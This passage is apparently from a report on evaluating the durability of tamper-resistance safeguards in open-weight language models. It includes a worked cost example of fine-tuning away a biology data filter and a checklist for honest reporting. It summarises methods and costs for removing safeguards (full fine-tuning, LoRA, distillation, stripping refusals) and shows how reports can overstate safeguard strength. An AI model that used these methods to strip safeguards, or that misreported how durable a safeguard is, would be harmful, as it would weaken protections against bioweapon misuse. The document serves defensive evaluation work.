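Setting the budget as a fixed sum requires no information about the original training. Anyone with the weights can run an attack and record the chips, hours and prices. For a closed model, the developer has to run the attack or give an outside evaluator access. The combined test requires both these records and the model's pretraining compute.

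Under any budget rule, outsiders can design a better attack if they know how the safeguard works, but developers disclose little about it. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. They also note that documentation often omits how much data a filter removed, a figure that would help an evaluator estimate how much text an attacker has to put back.

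### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model on 1 January 2027 after filtering text on biological weapons from its training data. The figures in this example are invented.

The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 4×10^10 × 2×10^13 = 4.8×10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $10 million at $3 per hour, for the main run alone.

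An outside evaluator spends $100,000 on 100 short trials of several attacks, including full fine-tuning, LoRA and changes to the model's internal activity. The most promising is full fine-tuning after rescaling the weights. The evaluator repeats it with three seeds and continues each run until it succeeds. A run succeeds when the model reaches the score the evaluator set in advance for the withheld biology, keeps at least 90% of its general score, and gives answers that experts judge useful.

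The three runs take 60, 80 and 90 billion tokens, including repeats. The shortest uses 0.3% as many tokens as pretraining and takes 1.44×10^22 FLOP, or 10,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of $30,000. The average cost is about $38,000, but the evaluator reports the lowest figure because an attacker can copy the settings and seed that worked best. Assembling the text costs another $8,000, which the evaluator lists separately.

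At release, the cheapest alternative is to buy answers from a stronger closed model and use them to fine-tune another open one, which costs $160,000 in total. Another developer has announced that it will release an equally capable open model on 1 July 2027, protected only by refusal training. Removing the refusals will cost about $200.

The evaluator also estimates when the cost of attacking the filtered model will fall below $10,000. That will take about 3.3 years if only hardware improves, by 1.4× a year, and about nine months if better algorithms also help the attacker, for a combined rate of 4.2× a year. The rival model arrives before either date, so the evaluator expects the safeguard to stop being a barrier on 1 July 2027. Retraining the model from scratch does not affect this date, because the crossover formula gives 5.3 years even if algorithms make only training cheaper.

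| Rule | Attack must cost more than | Verdict at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | $100,000 | Fails |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Passes, until 1 July 2027 |
| $1 million | $1 million | Fails |
| 1% and $10,000 | $100,000 | Fails |
| 1% and $1 million | $1 million | Fails |

The pass is provisional, but the $30,000 attack makes the failures certain.

A better safeguard would help less than the table suggests. If the attack cost just over $100,000, the model would pass the 1% test and the safeguard would stop attackers with budgets between $30,000 and $100,000, but only for six months. No safeguard on this model could stop an attacker with $1 million, who can get the same capability through distillation for $160,000. The developer could truthfully say that the cheapest attack found cost $30,000 in chip time and that the filter should hinder attackers with $10,000 until about July 2027,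 which is more informative than calling the model "tamper-resistant".

### What an honest report contains

The list below comes mainly from the calculations and comparisons above. A checklist in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* supports the items on attacks and success criteria, but does not cover the compute ratio or an expiry date.

| Item to report | Misleading claim possible without it |
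|---|---|
| Numerator, and whether it includes searches, data and wages | "The attack takes 12% of pretraining compute", when one run takes 0.3% and the rest went on 39 failed trials |
| Denominator, and whether it includes teachers, synthetic data and later training | "Undoing the safeguard takes 1% of the compute used to build the model", when the figure omits the teacher |
| Attacks tried, with their settings and seeds | "Attackers could not remove the safeguard", when the evaluator tried one attack with one seed |
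| Whether testing stopped before the safeguard broke | "The safeguard withstands fine-tuning", when no run was longer than 500 steps |
| Success criterion, with general ability before and after | "The attack failed", when the model could still give the dangerous answer in another format |
| Date of the test and the prices used | "Undoing the safeguard costs $30,000", when that was the price three years ago |
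| Expiry or review date, with the cheapest alternative | "The safeguard stops attackers with $10,000", when they can now download an equally capable model without it |

A report should list every attack with its result, because an average can hide one that works. The original evaluation of TAR reported the average result of 28 attacks. LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence but accounted for only two of the 28. If those two had raised the model's score to 60% and the other 26 had left it at 25%, the average would have been 27.5%, and the defence would have appeared to work.

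Repeating an attack with different seeds can also change the result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a rerun of three of TAR's original attacks with five seeds each. The original evaluation reported that two of the three failed completely and the third brought the score on biology questions to about 45%. In the rerun, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

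A report should also show results throughout the attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Few Steps Further* for six defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes, or 3,375 steps, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. They also attacked an undefended version of each model in the same way. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. With the largest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

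Being more harmful than at release is a low bar, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. But the attacks were tiny compared with pretraining. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, the longest attack processed about 8 million tokens, less than 0.0001% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr throughout the attack. Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether VAA would survive a longer attack, so the accurate description of the result is "not broken after 3,375 steps". The defended model's general score was also only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

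The undefended model in such a comparison should be the same model without the defence. *TamperTest* compared defended versions of Llama 3 8B with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a later release. The best defended version scored 0.321 and the undefended model scored 0.316. The difference between the two releases could easily explain a gap that small.

The success criterion should specify the question format. A model protected with an early version of TAR scored about 25% on biology questions in the standard multiple-choice format, no better than guessing. When evaluators put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45% without any fine-tuning.

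The criterion must also state how much ability the model may lose. In *TamperBench*, raising this limit from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness scores, especially for two small Qwen3 models. An evaluator could therefore make a safeguard look stronger by lowering the limit or weaker by raising it.

The developer should review the claim on a fixed date, and also whenever someone releases a comparable model without the safeguard or publishes an attack that needs less compute, because the claim can become false before that date.
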